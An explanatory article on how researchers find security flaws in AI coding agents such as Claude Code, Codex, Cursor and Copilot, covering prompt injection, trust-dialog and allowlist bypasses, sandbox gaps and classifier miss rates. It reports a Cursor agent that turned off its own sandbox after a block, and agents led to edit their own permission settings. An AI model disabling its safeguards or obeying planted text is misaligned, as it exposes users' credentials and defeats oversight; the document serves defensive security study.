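# Security flaws in AI coding agents: how they are found and what they show about sandboxes

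## How coding agents run commands and what confines them

A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads and edits code and runs commands through tools. Well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Anysphere's Cursor, Google's Gemini CLI, and GitHub Copilot. Earlier programming assistants mostly suggested lines of code for a developer to accept or ignore. A developer can ask an agent to "run the tests and fix the failure", and it searches the project, runs the tests, edits files and reruns the tests, often for dozens of steps without a pause.

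A coding agent usually runs commands on the developer's own machine, with the developer's access. That machine tends to hold passwords, keys to cloud accounts and an employer's source code. The makers of coding agents have therefore put several checks between the model and the machine, and security researchers have reported many flaws in those checks. A flaw's effect on overall safety depends on which check failed and which protections still worked.

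### The agent loop

The model in a coding agent takes in and produces text, and cannot run anything itself. An ordinary program around it, called the harness, runs the commands. In each round, the harness sends the model the conversation so far, and the model replies with either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as reading a file or running a shell command. The harness carries out the call and adds the result to the text for the next round. This cycle repeats until the model returns a final answer. Anthropic describes the same cycle to developers who build their own agents on Claude Code.

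Anthropic's guide to Claude Code gives "fix the failing tests" as an example task. The model might request a run of the test suite, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and request another run. The model chooses each step based on the last result, so the sequence isn't set in advance. According to the guide, the agent can run any command that the user could run from the command line.

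As the agent works, text fills the model's context window. In Claude Code, the window holds the user's messages, file contents, command output, Anthropic's system instructions, and the project's CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the agent.

### Why prompt injection is possible

All of this reaches the model as one stream of text. The harness can mark one passage as the user's words and another as the contents of a file, but models learn to treat the two differently only through training, and nothing in their design forces them to treat a file only as data. Database software avoids a similar problem by sending commands and data through separate channels, so that data cannot run as a command, but current language models have only one channel.

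In prompt injection, an attacker exploits the gap by planting text in material that the agent reads, and the model follows it as if it were an instruction from the user. In the test example, the text could be in a source file, the documentation of a downloaded package or an error message. The attacker doesn't need access to the developer's machine.

A harness can reduce the chance that malicious content leads the model to request something harmful. For most web fetches, Claude Code uses a separate model call to read the page and passes only that call's answer to the main model. A probe on Anthropic's servers also scans tool results for suspicious content before the model reads them. Anthropic's security documentation says, however, that no system is completely immune. The remaining layers make sense on the assumption that the model will eventually request something harmful.

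### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a developer copies a stranger's repository and opens it in Claude Code, intending to type "run the tests and fix the failure".

Repositories can carry settings for coding agents, including hooks and MCP servers. A hook is a command that the agent runs automatically at a set event, such as the start of a session. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools and data, and an MCP server is a program that supplies such tools. Hooks and MCP servers can both execute code before the model reads anything, so an attack through them does not need prompt injection. Claude Code's harness therefore asks the user whether to trust a folder when it is first opened, before the user can type anything else. It asks separately about MCP servers that the project lists. As of August 2026, Anthropic documented that non-interactive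 runs, such as those in automated build systems, skip this trust check.

Codex has a similar gate. According to *Before the First Prompt* (Vaughan, 2026), it leaves a project's settings inactive, loads no hooks and skips MCP servers until the user trusts the folder. The MCP servers then start immediately, before the first prompt. Vaughan reports that version 0.122.0 stopped untrusted projects from loading hooks, version 0.129.0 began to skip each hook until the user had reviewed its exact definition, and version 0.131.0 added a full review screen at startup. The source is a personal blog, not OpenAI's documentation, so the version numbers are less certain than the general design.

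After the user accepts the folder, the harness combines settings from the organisation, the user and the repository. Claude Code ignores repository settings that would start a session with permission checks off or switch off file isolation. Unless the user or an administrator has locked the sandbox settings, it does accept a repository's list of commands to run outside the sandbox. Those commands still need permission, but a user who clicks through the trust dialog also accepts the list, possibly without having looked at it.

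When the developer types the request, the model generates a call to run the project's test command. The harness checks the command against the user's rules. Some rules block commands, some require the user's approval, and some form an allowlist of commands that can run without asking. The rules match the command's text, so an allowlist entry for a JavaScript project's usual test command approves whatever the repository's author has assigned to that name.

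If no rule settles the matter, the outcome depends on the permission mode. In Manual mode, the user sees a permission prompt, which asks for approval before a sensitive action. In auto mode, according to Anthropic's documentation, the harness allows most read-only actions and most edits inside the project folder, and sends nearly everything else to a classifier. The classifier is a second language model meant to block actions that go beyond the request, touch unfamiliar infrastructure or appear to result from hostile text. When Claude Code itself sends requests to the classifier, it removes tool results so that text planted in a file cannot reach the classifier directly. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, an interactive session goes back to asking the user.

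The case for having a classifier approve commands instead of the user rests largely on evidence that people stop reading the permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of them; an earlier Anthropic engineering post gave roughly 93%. A high approval rate alone is weak evidence, since most of the commands are harmless. The 2026 post also describes an experiment that provides stronger evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session and replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

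Anthropic published these numbers to justify a change in its own product, and the testers were not protecting their own code or credentials, so they were probably less careful than they would be at work. Still, the gap is too wide for these factors to explain easily. The published counts also imply that 110 of the commands, about one in ten, got past both the human and the classifier.

Permission to run leaves open what the command can do once it is running. That is the business of the sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files, processes and network addresses a program can reach. If the developer has turned it on, the harness starts the test command inside it, and the operating system enforces the limits on that process and on every process it starts. Anthropic's current documentation gives the limits for Claude Code:

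- The command can write to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folder the user has added.
- It can read almost the whole machine, including files of credentials, unless the user blocks them.
- Even inside the project folder it cannot write to the agent's settings, to git hooks or to shell startup files. Programs outside the sandbox later load or run these files, so a command that could edit them could give itself wider access.

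Unlike the earlier layers, the sandbox makes the operating system return an error when a test suite tries to change a file outside the permitted directories, even if the model proposed the command and the classifier and the user approved it.

Claude Code lets some commands run outside its sandbox by design. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the model may request a retry outside it. The permission mode determines who approves the retry, but if the command matches an allowlist entry, the retry runs without a prompt. The user can disable these retries. If the sandbox cannot start, for example because a component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it by default.

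A sandboxed command can reach the network, for example to download a package for the tests, only through a proxy. The proxy is a program that runs on the host, meaning the user's machine outside the sandbox. It checks the requested server's name against a list of permitted domains, which starts empty. In Manual mode, the user decides about each new domain. In auto mode, the model lists the servers along with the command, the classifier evaluates them together, and the approval lasts for that one command. By default the proxy does not decrypt traffic, so it checks only the stated destination. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can open a path for exfiltration, which means sending data to a party who should not have it.

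The test output then returns to the context, and the model requests an edit to the faulty file. This edit runs outside the sandbox because Claude Code's file tools run in the harness, where they follow permission rules. In auto mode, an ordinary edit inside the project folder goes through without classifier review. The second test run passes through the command checks again. Researchers have found a way past each of these layers in at least one product.

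### Kinds of sandbox

The lightest sandboxes use restrictions that the operating system already offers. On macOS, they use Seatbelt, which makes the kernel, the core of the operating system, block any operation that a profile does not permit. On Linux, makers combine several mechanisms. Bubblewrap starts a process with some folders read-only or absent, and sometimes with no network. Landlock lets a process permanently give up access to files for itself and its child processes. Seccomp filters system calls, the requests that a program makes to the kernel. Claude Code builds on bubblewrap and uses an optional seccomp filter to block Unix sockets, which let a program communicate with services on the same machine. Without that filter, a sandboxed command may be able to use an unsandboxed service to act for it.

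Claude Code's built-in sandbox confines only shell commands. Its file and web tools, hooks and local MCP servers run outside the sandbox, and the hooks and servers have the user's full access. So blocking a credentials file in the sandbox settings does not stop the file-reading tool from opening it. To confine everything within one boundary, Anthropic advises running the whole agent inside its separate sandbox program or a container, a packaged environment with its own files.

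Containers and operating-system sandboxes share the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw can let an attacker escape them. A virtual machine runs its own kernel on simulated hardware, which exposes much less of the host to attack. Cloud execution puts that virtual machine in someone else's data centre, away from the developer's files.

| Arrangement | What enforces the limits | What usually stays outside |
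|---|---|---|
| Sandbox around each shell command | The host's kernel | The harness, file and web tools, hooks, MCP servers, the network proxy |
| Sandbox or container around the whole agent | The host's kernel | The network proxy, and any host folder or socket that the user shares |
| Virtual machine on the developer's computer | Virtualisation software and a separate kernel | Shared folders, and any service that the machine can log in to |
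| Cloud session | The provider's virtualisation | Stored credentials, the proxy for git, the remote repository |

Anthropic's hosted sessions keep the developer's GitHub credential outside the virtual machine, whereas local sandboxes mostly leave users to decide where to keep credentials. The machine holds a short-lived substitute, and a proxy outside it attaches the real credential to each request. When Anthropic launched the service in October 2025, it said the proxy checked, for example, that the agent pushed only to the configured branch. According to the current documentation, the proxy refuses branch deletions and pushes of anything other than a branch, but the repository's own protection rules on GitHub determine which branches the agent can push to. A developer who has set no such rules gets less protection than the launch description suggested.

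That launch post, Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), also gives the clearest explanation of why a sandbox has to restrict both file and network access. A hijacked agent with unrestricted network access can send out the user's keys, and one with unrestricted file access can alter something that runs outside the sandbox and reach the network that way. The post reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use. It doesn't explain how this was measured, and a drop in prompts doesn't show how many attacks were stopped. The post also claims that a sandbox fully isolates even a successful prompt injection, but Anthropic's current documentation calls sandboxing "not a complete isolation boundary".

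Sandboxes also stop some tools from working. Docker does not work inside Claude Code's sandbox, and neither do most database drivers or, on macOS, git over SSH. Developers usually exempt the tool from the sandbox, so it runs with full access. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance for reasons like this. Individual developers have to do the maintenance, and many will choose the quickest way to get a build working.

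### Current defaults

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and unavailable on native Windows. New users get auto mode, which Anthropic made the starting mode on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. From version 2.1.283, auto mode is the built-in default for interactive terminal sessions and the VS Code editor on every plan, with exceptions such as organisations under Anthropic's configuration for health data. So unless someone changes a setting, a shell command runs with the user's full access once a rule or the classifier allows it.

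Many people change the settings, mostly to reduce checks. Anthropic reported in an August 2026 post that 25% of interactive sessions started in the mode that bypasses permission prompts. As of June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one allowlist rule for shell commands. Nearly all of those users had a rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, though auto mode suspends such rules while it is on.

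Other makers have chosen different defaults. In its 2025 releases, Codex ran commands in a sandbox by default, with no network access unless the user granted it. It used Seatbelt on macOS and Landlock with seccomp on Linux. Cursor 2.0, released in October 2025, did much the same on macOS for commands outside the user's allowlist. In 2025, Gemini CLI normally left its sandbox off unless the user turned it on. These settings may well have changed since. By July 2026, Codex had a Full Access mode and a mode called Auto-review, which Anthropic treats in its post as the counterpart of auto mode. Readers therefore need to know the version and configuration to tell who was exposed to a reported flaw in any of these products.

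### The vocabulary of reported flaws

A CVE, short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, is a public identifier for one disclosed vulnerability. Organisations authorised by the CVE Program assign these identifiers, and some software makers assign them for their own products.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives a flaw a severity score from 0 to 10 based on a fixed set of questions, such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network and whether a user has to do something first. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and scores of 9.0 or above are critical. People usually quote the base score, which measures how easy and how damaging an attack would be, but not how likely anyone is to attempt it.

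A security advisory is a developer's public notice of a flaw, the versions it affects and the fix. A bug bounty is a developer's standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws under its rules. Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately to the developer before publishing it, and waiting for a fix or a deadline, often 90 days.

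## How outside researchers find flaws and what the counts mean

The people who report flaws in coding agents through coordinated disclosure often work outside the company that makes the product. Many work for security firms, which gain publicity from a striking find. Others work alone, such as Johann Rehberger, who published a long series of flaws in August 2025 and did much of the work in evenings and at weekends. Outsiders rarely see a developer's internal tests or design documents, so they work from the product, its public documentation and sometimes its source code. Where they choose to look affects which flaws become public.

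### Reading the documentation and the code

A product's documentation is an easy place to start looking for flaws, because a researcher can compare the documented behaviour with what the program does. Check Point Research, part of the security company Check Point, began this way with Claude Code. The researchers noted that anyone allowed to contribute to a project can change its shared settings file, and set out to learn what a malicious version could do. They first reported that hooks in an untrusted project could run code on the developer's machine. The sharing feature worked as described, but attackers could use it too. Reading the documentation also revealed a fault in how Claude Code's sandbox handled an empty network allowlist.

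Other flaws are easiest to see in the code. Anthropic's filesystem MCP server gives a model access to chosen folders. To decide whether a requested path was permitted, it checked whether the path began with the same characters as a permitted one, as the programmer Simon Willison explains in *The Summer of Johann* (2025). Two different folders can have paths that begin alike, so the check could approve a folder that the user had never shared. A reader can spot this mistake without running the program, and Rehberger and another researcher, Elad Beber, reported it independently. Researchers can also examine closed-source agents to some extent, because they can unpack a program that runs on the user's machine.

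### SneakPeek and its incomplete first fix

Researchers also test whether a patch covers routes close to the one they reported. Noma Labs, Noma Security's research group, did this with SneakPeek, a flaw it published in October 2026.

Claude Code Desktop, the desktop version of the agent, has a preview pane that automatically displays HTML files when the agent reads or edits them. HTML files can contain JavaScript, so displaying a stranger's file can mean running a stranger's program. Cybernews' *Claude Code's preview pane could leak your secrets* lists the three layers that Anthropic had put in the way:

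- A Content Security Policy, which is a set of rules attached to a page, blocked scripts from running.
- Origin isolation limited what the displayed page could reach.
- A request filter controlled which files and addresses the pane could load.

These layers depended on how a file reached the pane. The app loaded HTML files smaller than 256 KB in a form that carried the policy, but it saved larger ones to a temporary file and opened them from there without the policy. *SneakPeek* (Blanco, 2026), an account for the hosting company Donweb, explains why the other two layers failed. A page opened from the temporary file counted as a local file, so it was no longer isolated from the rest of the disk. The request filter switched on only when the pane was showing a local development server, so it was off for a plain file. The three layers gave much less protection than three independent barriers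 would have, because a single change in the loading path removed all of them.

Noma's demonstration used a repository with source code, tests and a test coverage report, which is often a large file. When the developer asked Claude Code to review the report, the hidden script could read SSH keys, cloud credentials and access tokens and send them out without any further permission prompt. Blanco points out that the developer still had to ask the agent to open the file, although some articles called the attack "zero-click".

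In this attack, the model requested an ordinary file, as the user had asked, and the damage came from the part of the app that displayed it. The attack didn't depend on prompt injection, and a better-trained model would not have helped. Claude Code's built-in sandbox would not have helped either, because the attack ran no shell command.

Noma reported the flaw on 4 July 2026, and Anthropic rated its severity 8.7 out of 10. Anthropic's first fix stopped the page from reading local files directly, but Noma then found that the page could still read them through a separate script that the fix did not cover. Cybersecurity360's *SneakPeek* dates the first fix to 24 July, while Blanco, citing the trade publication Dark Reading and Noma's press release, gives 9 July. The earlier date seems more likely. According to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot,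 Codex* (2026), Noma filed a report on 24 July that Anthropic accepted, which would make sense if Noma had just found a way around a fix already in use.

Anthropic released the final fix on 17 August in version 1.30096.1, 44 days after the first report. Blanco describes it as a deeper change to the architecture and found no reports of real attacks. Most of the technical detail in the press comes from Noma, which had a strong incentive to make the flaw sound serious. But Anthropic's severity rating and two rounds of fixes are good evidence that the flaw was real.

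A retest can also confirm a fix. CodeAnt AI's *A Finder Authorization Bypass in Claude Code Computer Use on macOS* describes a flaw in the feature that lets Claude Code click and type in other applications. The user approves each application for the session, but the researchers got the agent to control Finder and Terminal without approval for either. Anthropic rated the flaw 7.7 and fixed it in version 2.1.243. CodeAnt then retested it and found that the fix held.

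### One idea on many tools

A researcher who finds a weakness in one coding agent can try the same idea on its competitors, which often have similar designs. Pillar Security did this with escapes from file and process isolation, and Forever Security did it with the small browsers built into coding tools.

A normal browser treats every page as potentially hostile. A page can't run commands on the computer, a local file can't read the user's other files, and only the browser can write to the address bar. Makers of coding tools had relaxed some of these rules so that an agent could preview a project or read an open tab. Forever tested Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Codex, Claude Desktop and Microsoft's editor VS Code, and one of the three rules failed in each.

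In Cursor, a web page could hide a command for the agent behind a harmless-looking button, and the user had to press Enter once to approve it. Cursor's sandbox blocked the command. The agent then turned the sandbox off and tried again, although nothing on the page told it to. The attack depended on the model and did not always work. Cursor patched the flaw on 1 October 2026. The retry is worrying for anyone relying on a sandbox because the operating system enforced the limit correctly, but the agent had the authority to remove it.

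In Copilot, a page could display a false address above a fake sign-in form. GitHub fixed this flaw in version 1.1.29. In Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop, a local file could read data outside its own project. Help Net Security reported that Codex and VS Code still had no fix on 29 October.

Rehberger planned a broader series, the Month of AI Bugs, with more than 20 posts, mostly on coding agents. In the announcement on his blog Embrace the Red, *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025), he wrote that every coding agent he had reviewed had vulnerabilities. By 15 August he had published findings on ChatGPT, Codex, Cursor, Amp, Devin, OpenHands, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Google's Jules, among others.

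The same few mistakes kept turning up. Cursor drew diagrams that could include images from outside addresses, and requesting such an image could send private data to that address. In both Amp and GitHub Copilot, the agent was allowed to edit files, and a prompt injection could get it to edit a settings file that governed its own permissions. It could then run commands that had previously needed approval.

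Rehberger named the common pattern the "AI Kill Chain". Prompt injection turns the agent into a confused deputy, a trusted program led to use its authority for someone who lacks it. The harness then carries out the tool call automatically. His conference paper, *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026), reports over two dozen previously unknown flaws. He blames developers for relying on the model's output as a security control, for weak isolation, and, in some products, for having no human approval.

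Rehberger waited 90 or 120 days before publishing flaws that developers had left open. Willison found the number of these flaws alarming, and thought that for most of them, a fix would have made the product much less useful. If he's right, many of these flaws come from what the product is meant to do, and an ordinary patch won't remove them.

Ari Marzouk's project, IDEsaster, targeted the code editor around the agent, also called an integrated development environment (IDE). Over six months Marzouk found more than 30 flaws, and 24 of them had CVEs when The Hacker News (2025) covered the work in December. The affected products included Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro, GitHub Copilot, Zed, Roo Code, Junie and Cline.

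Marzouk's attacks used editor features that predated AI agents by years, whereas many earlier attacks had changed the agent's own configuration. Planted text steered the model into editing a file, the harness made the edit without asking the user, and the editor then acted on the edited file. In one group of attacks, the editor fetched an outside resource mentioned in the file and leaked data through the request. In others, the edit changed editor or workspace settings so that the editor launched a program chosen by the attacker. The settings attacks worked only if the tool approved file edits automatically, which was the default for files inside the project.

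Marzouk told The Hacker News that AI editors "effectively ignore the base software (IDE) in their threat model", the set of attacks a design is meant to withstand. A sandbox that covers only shell commands can therefore miss the whole attack, because the agent makes a permitted edit with its file tool and the editor then carries out the rest of the attack with the user's full access.

According to Marzouk, cross-product attacks affected every AI editor he tested. This is strong evidence of a shared design problem, but readers can infer little from it about how often an attack would succeed in practice, which depends on whether the model follows the planted text.

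### Searching with AI models

Language models can also do some of the searching. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026), a Newsweek article, reports dozens of flaws that the firm Alt Security found in MCP software. The headline is misleading because the flaws were in software that other developers had built on MCP, which Anthropic introduced, and the researchers reported no breach of Anthropic's own systems. Noa Hen, a co-founder of Alt Security, said the mistakes were mostly in how developers had implemented MCP, not in the protocol.

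The best-supported finding is a flaw in Amazon Web Services' API MCP Server, which connects AI assistants to Amazon's cloud. The researchers got past some of its authentication checks and carried out unauthorised operations in a test account. Amazon confirmed the flaw in a bulletin on 27 October 2026 and told users to upgrade. Alt Security also reported three flaws in an MCP tool for working with code repositories and one in Ruflo, an open-source AI platform.

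The team began with human-led research and then used an AI testing tool called Peter to speed up the search, which took three days, according to Yuval Elbar, one of the researchers. Matthews doesn't give the rate of false alarms or estimate how much human effort went into checking, both of which matter when measuring how well AI bug finders perform. By late November, developers had fixed the five flaws that Alt Security had published. Many of the dozens it had reported privately were still unfixed, so for now the firm's own statement is the only evidence for the larger number. Even if the three days leave out a good deal of preparation, searches like this could find flaws faster than developers can fix them.

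### What users report

Security researchers look for flaws that an attacker could use, while ordinary users report any problem that interferes with their work. In *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (2026), Zhang, Uddin and colleagues studied the reports users filed in the public GitHub repositories of Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI.

The researchers collected issues that were labelled as bugs and closed by 12 December 2025. They removed duplicates, tests, obsolete reports and cases of user error, which left 3,864 bugs. Two authors inspected the reports independently. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Three authors read 200 reports from each tool and grouped them into categories based on what they found. They then applied these categories to the remaining reports, adding new ones where needed.

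| Tool | Closed bug reports | Kept for the study | Security bugs | Share of kept reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 3,536 | 2,343 | 37 | 1.6% |
| Codex | 1,897 | 1,192 | 22 | 1.8% |
| Gemini CLI | 618 | 329 | 7 | 2.1% |
| Total | 6,051 | 3,864 | 66 | 1.7% |

Most of the causes were ordinary software problems. Connections to outside services accounted for 21.4% of the bugs and configuration for 15.9%, followed by the user interface (11.1%) and differences between platforms (10.5%). The model's own behaviour caused 10.0%. SneakPeek also had an ordinary cause, since one loading path lacked protections that another had.

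Of the 160 bugs traced to permissions and security, 133 involved a tool that had too little access or was blocked by a platform restriction. Users complained far more often about protections that stopped their work than about protections that failed. The same problem leads developers to exempt a tool from the sandbox when a build won't run.

The share of bugs in the public tracker that are classed as security issues, under 2%, is an unreliable estimate of how many bugs in these tools threaten security. Someone who finds a serious flaw is supposed to report it privately, so the tracker misses many of the worst cases. The security category is also broad, and includes destructive actions taken without proper confirmation and installation instructions that encouraged people to run Claude Code with administrator rights.

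### Why the counts do not rank the tools

In the table, Claude Code has the most security bugs, but Gemini CLI has the highest share of bugs that are security bugs. Which one looks worst therefore depends on whether we compare counts or shares. Gemini CLI has only seven security bugs, so the differences between the shares could easily be chance.

Popularity inflates the number of reported flaws. Claude Code's repository had 14,804 issues of all kinds in the study, against 3,883 for Codex. A widely used product gets more reports from users. It also attracts researchers, because a flaw in it puts more people at risk and brings the finder more attention. Noma and Forever, for example, reported ways for a local page to read files through Claude's desktop app within three weeks of each other. The cost of testing can reduce the number of reports. Rehberger spent $500 to test Devin. A tool with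 few published flaws may be well built, or few people may have examined it.

Developers also differ in what they publish. IDEsaster shows this unusually clearly because Marzouk used the same techniques on several products. His technique for leaking data through an outside resource led to CVEs for Cursor, Roo Code and Junie. GitHub Copilot and Kiro were also vulnerable but got no CVE for it, and Anthropic responded with a security warning for Claude Code. In a table of CVEs, Copilot, Kiro and Claude Code would look safer than the other three.

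Even one company's decisions can be hard to predict. Anthropic declined a report that Forever filed on 23 July 2026, on the grounds that the user had already chosen to trust the project folder, but accepted one that Noma filed the next day. Both reports concerned the same kind of file access in the same app, though they may have differed in ways that justified the different decisions. A declined report usually doesn't result in an advisory, whether or not the behaviour is dangerous.

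Some fixes have no CVE, or get one late. Blanco found no CVE for SneakPeek on 15 October, about two months after the final fix, so anyone relying on CVE listings would have missed a flaw that Anthropic rated 8.7. When CodeAnt AI published its finding, the fix was out but the CVE and the advisory were still pending. Developers who publish an advisory for every fix, including fixes for flaws their own staff find, will look worse in these counts than developers who patch without publishing one.

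It is unclear what counts as one flaw. SneakPeek combined three faults, and a database might list it once, three times or not at all. Adversa AI's *Top AI Coding Agent security resources* (2026) describes the same trust boundary failing in six products in July 2026, which could count as one discovery or six flaws. The totals from the big searches can't be added together either, because the searches overlap. CVE-2025-53773, a flaw in GitHub Copilot, appears in both Rehberger's series and Marzouk's IDEsaster. Rehberger exploited it by changing the setting that approves commands automatically, and Marzouk by changing which program the editor runs.

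A fairer comparison would have one team run the same test on several products and record the versions and settings. Forever's browser tests and Marzouk's work on editors come closest, but they don't produce a ranking either, because every product tested had at least one flaw.

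## Flaws in trust prompts and command approval

Researchers have found ways to bypass both the trust dialog, which covers a folder's settings, and the permission prompts and allowlists that cover single commands. Many published cases involve Claude Code, but Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Amp and Amazon's Kiro have had similar flaws.

### Settings that act before the user agrees

The trust dialog should guarantee that nothing in a folder acts on the machine until the user agrees, and that the user knows what agreeing allows. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes three flaws in Claude Code that each broke one of these guarantees. Check Point published it in February 2026 and called the flaws critical, which is the firm's own label, not a CVSS rating.

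The first flaw concerned hooks. The dialog's wording suggested that Claude Code would execute files only "with your permission", and the agent did ask before running ordinary shell commands. The researchers expected it to ask before running a hook too, but their harmless test program started as soon as they accepted the folder. Users had no way of knowing that accepting the folder also allowed hooks to run. Anthropic's fix was a more explicit warning.

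That warning also mentioned MCP servers, so the researchers next looked for a way to start a server without the user's consent. Claude Code has settings that approve a project's MCP servers in advance, which saves a team from approving them one by one. A repository could include those settings, and Claude Code applied them at startup. The test program opened on top of the trust dialog before the user had answered it. After the fix, Claude Code waited for the user's consent before starting servers, whatever the repository's settings were.

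The third flaw could leak a user's API key without running any command. A project's settings could change the address to which Claude Code sends its requests, and Claude Code contacted that address before the user had answered the dialog. Each request carried the key, a secret that identifies the account and lets its holder bill usage to it. A thief could use the key to run up charges and to expose or destroy files that the developer's colleagues had uploaded, because files in a shared workspace on Anthropic's platform belong to the whole workspace.

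The second and third flaws have the same cause. A program has to read settings to start, and it has to start before it can show a dialog. Anything it does with those settings before the dialog appears happens without the user's consent. In *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI*, an article for the software company Sonar, Nizry examined this interval by logging which files Claude Code opened and which commands it ran.

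One of the commands was a routine git query about the project's state. A repository's git configuration can name a helper program for git to run, so running the query in a hostile repository could start an attacker's program. Version 2.0.34 stopped making that query before the dialog, but version 2.0.50 still ran five other git commands before it, and Nizry found a way to run a program through one of them, though it took more steps. Two project settings, one of them a hook, could also run commands before the dialog. Sonar had already written about nearly the same git problem in VS Code and the JetBrains editors, where it has CVE numbers from 2021 and 2022, so Anthropic's developers could have found this class of flaw in the public record.

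*How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes another case in Claude Code, CVE-2025-65099, in which a poisoned configuration file also ran code before the developer saw the trust dialog.

Two flaws from 2026 kept the dialog from appearing. According to *CVE-2026-33068* (2026), an entry in the public vulnerability database OSV, Claude Code determined its permission mode from settings files, including the repository's, before deciding whether to show the dialog. A repository could therefore choose a mode that skipped it.

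The other, CVE-2026-40068, involved a git feature that lets several working copies share one repository through a small file pointing to the common data. According to NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, Claude Code relied on this pointer to decide whether the user already trusted a folder, but did not verify the pointer. A hostile repository could point to a folder the user had trusted earlier, and its hooks then ran immediately. The attacker had to know or guess that folder's path, so the flaw is more useful against a chosen victim than against strangers. OSV's *GHSA-q5hj-mxqh-vv77* (2026) scores it 7.7, the same as CVE-2026-33068.

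| Flaw in Claude Code | What went wrong | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| Hooks (advisory GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6) | The dialog did not tell users that hooks would run | August 2025 |
| CVE-2025-59536 | The repository approved its own MCP servers | 1.0.111 |
| CVE-2026-21852 | Requests carried the API key to an address set by the repository | 2.0.65 |
| Sonar's git and settings findings | Startup steps ran programs before the dialog | 2.0.71 |
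| CVE-2026-33068 | The repository's settings suppressed the dialog | 2.1.53 |
| CVE-2026-40068 | The repository passed as a folder the user already trusted | 2.1.84 |

In *TrustFall*, a report for the security firm Adversa AI, Sergey (2026) argues that Anthropic should have reviewed every setting that a repository can control instead of patching them one at a time. The three CVEs from 59536 to 33068 support this, since each involved a project setting that could widen the agent's powers. A review of settings would probably have missed the git flaws, though, because the dangerous values were in git's own files. Finding those flaws required listing everything the program does before the dialog, as Nizry did.

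### Approval rules that misread a command

During a session, the approval rules should stop any command with side effects from running unless the user, or a rule the user has accepted, allows it. To reduce prompts, Claude Code used to run some commands without asking, such as those for printing text, sorting lines and opening manual pages, because they normally only read data. Some of these programs have options that write files or start other programs, so Claude Code checked each command against a text pattern designed to exclude dangerous uses.

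RyotaK, a security engineer at GMO Flatt Security, began looking into this after Claude Code ran a command without asking. RyotaK (2026), in *Pwning Claude Code in 8 Different Ways*, describes eight ways past the patterns, which failed for several reasons:

- Some patterns left out a dangerous option.
- Git accepts shortened option names, so a pattern that blocked the full name missed the abbreviation.
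- One text-processing command has a small language of its own, which can also start programs.
- Two patterns misjudged how a program would divide its command line. In one case, Claude Code took a word for an option's value when the program took it for the command to run.
- The shell replaces variables with their values before it runs a command, so the dangerous part could appear after the check had finished.

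All eight share the identifier CVE-2025-66032. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists scores of 9.8 (critical) under CVSS version 3 and 8.7 (high) under version 4. To exploit the flaw reliably, an attacker had to get hostile text into the model's context, usually by prompt injection. In CVE-2025-54795, an earlier flaw of the same kind in Claude Code, a parsing error let a command skip the confirmation prompt.

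Filtering the text of a command is fragile because the agent, the shell and the program being run each interpret that text differently. The agent checks it against a pattern, the shell splits it into words and fills in variables, and the program then reads the options by its own rules. A perfect filter would have to predict how the shell and every permitted program behave in whatever versions the user has installed, and an attacker needs only one command that the shell interprets differently from the filter.

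Anthropic responded in version 1.0.93 by replacing the list of forbidden patterns with an allowlist. If the developers forget to include a safe form of a command on an allowlist, the user sees an unnecessary prompt, whereas a dangerous option missing from a list of forbidden patterns lets the command run silently.

An allowlist still depends on the agent recognising everything that counts as a command. Liu and colleagues report that in Cursor before version 2.3, commands built into the shell bypassed the allowlist even when it was empty (CVE-2026-22708). Fluid Attacks' *Remote command execution In @github/copilot* describes a related weakness in GitHub Copilot's command-line tool, which could classify a harmful shell expression as read-only.

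A filter can also parse a command correctly but fail to account for what the command can do. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a 2026 position paper, cites a case in which Claude Code allowed a network diagnostic command without approval, even though an attacker could use the command's address lookup to leak secrets.

Auto mode, which now handles approval for many Claude Code users, uses a classifier that tries to judge a command by its likely effect. Anthropic says the classifier checks for unsaved changes before a git command that could discard work, and checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted before a push. Matching the text of a command is not enough, since the same push may be routine in one repository and a leak in another. But the classifier replaces a fixed rule with a check that is right only most of the time. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation,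 tested it with synthetic attacks inserted into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, it missed 7% of the attacks, down from 12%. The attacks were built to defeat it, so the miss rate in ordinary use could be very different.

### Agents that edit their own settings

In several products, the agent could change the settings meant to limit it, because they were stored in ordinary files, which coding agents are built to edit. An attacker can exploit this even if the repository was harmless when the user accepted the folder, because hostile text can reach the agent later, through a web page or a tool's output, and lead it to change the settings.

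GitHub Copilot's agent wrote its edits to disk before the user could review them, so it could turn off every confirmation by adding one line to the project's settings file. *GitHub Copilot*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, notes that this setting was experimental but present in the standard version. Rehberger reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Microsoft was already tracking it and released a fix in August under CVE-2025-53773. Marzouk and Markus Vervier of Persistent Security had also found the flaw at about the same time. Since three outsiders found it, it was probably easy to find, and attackers may well have noticed it.

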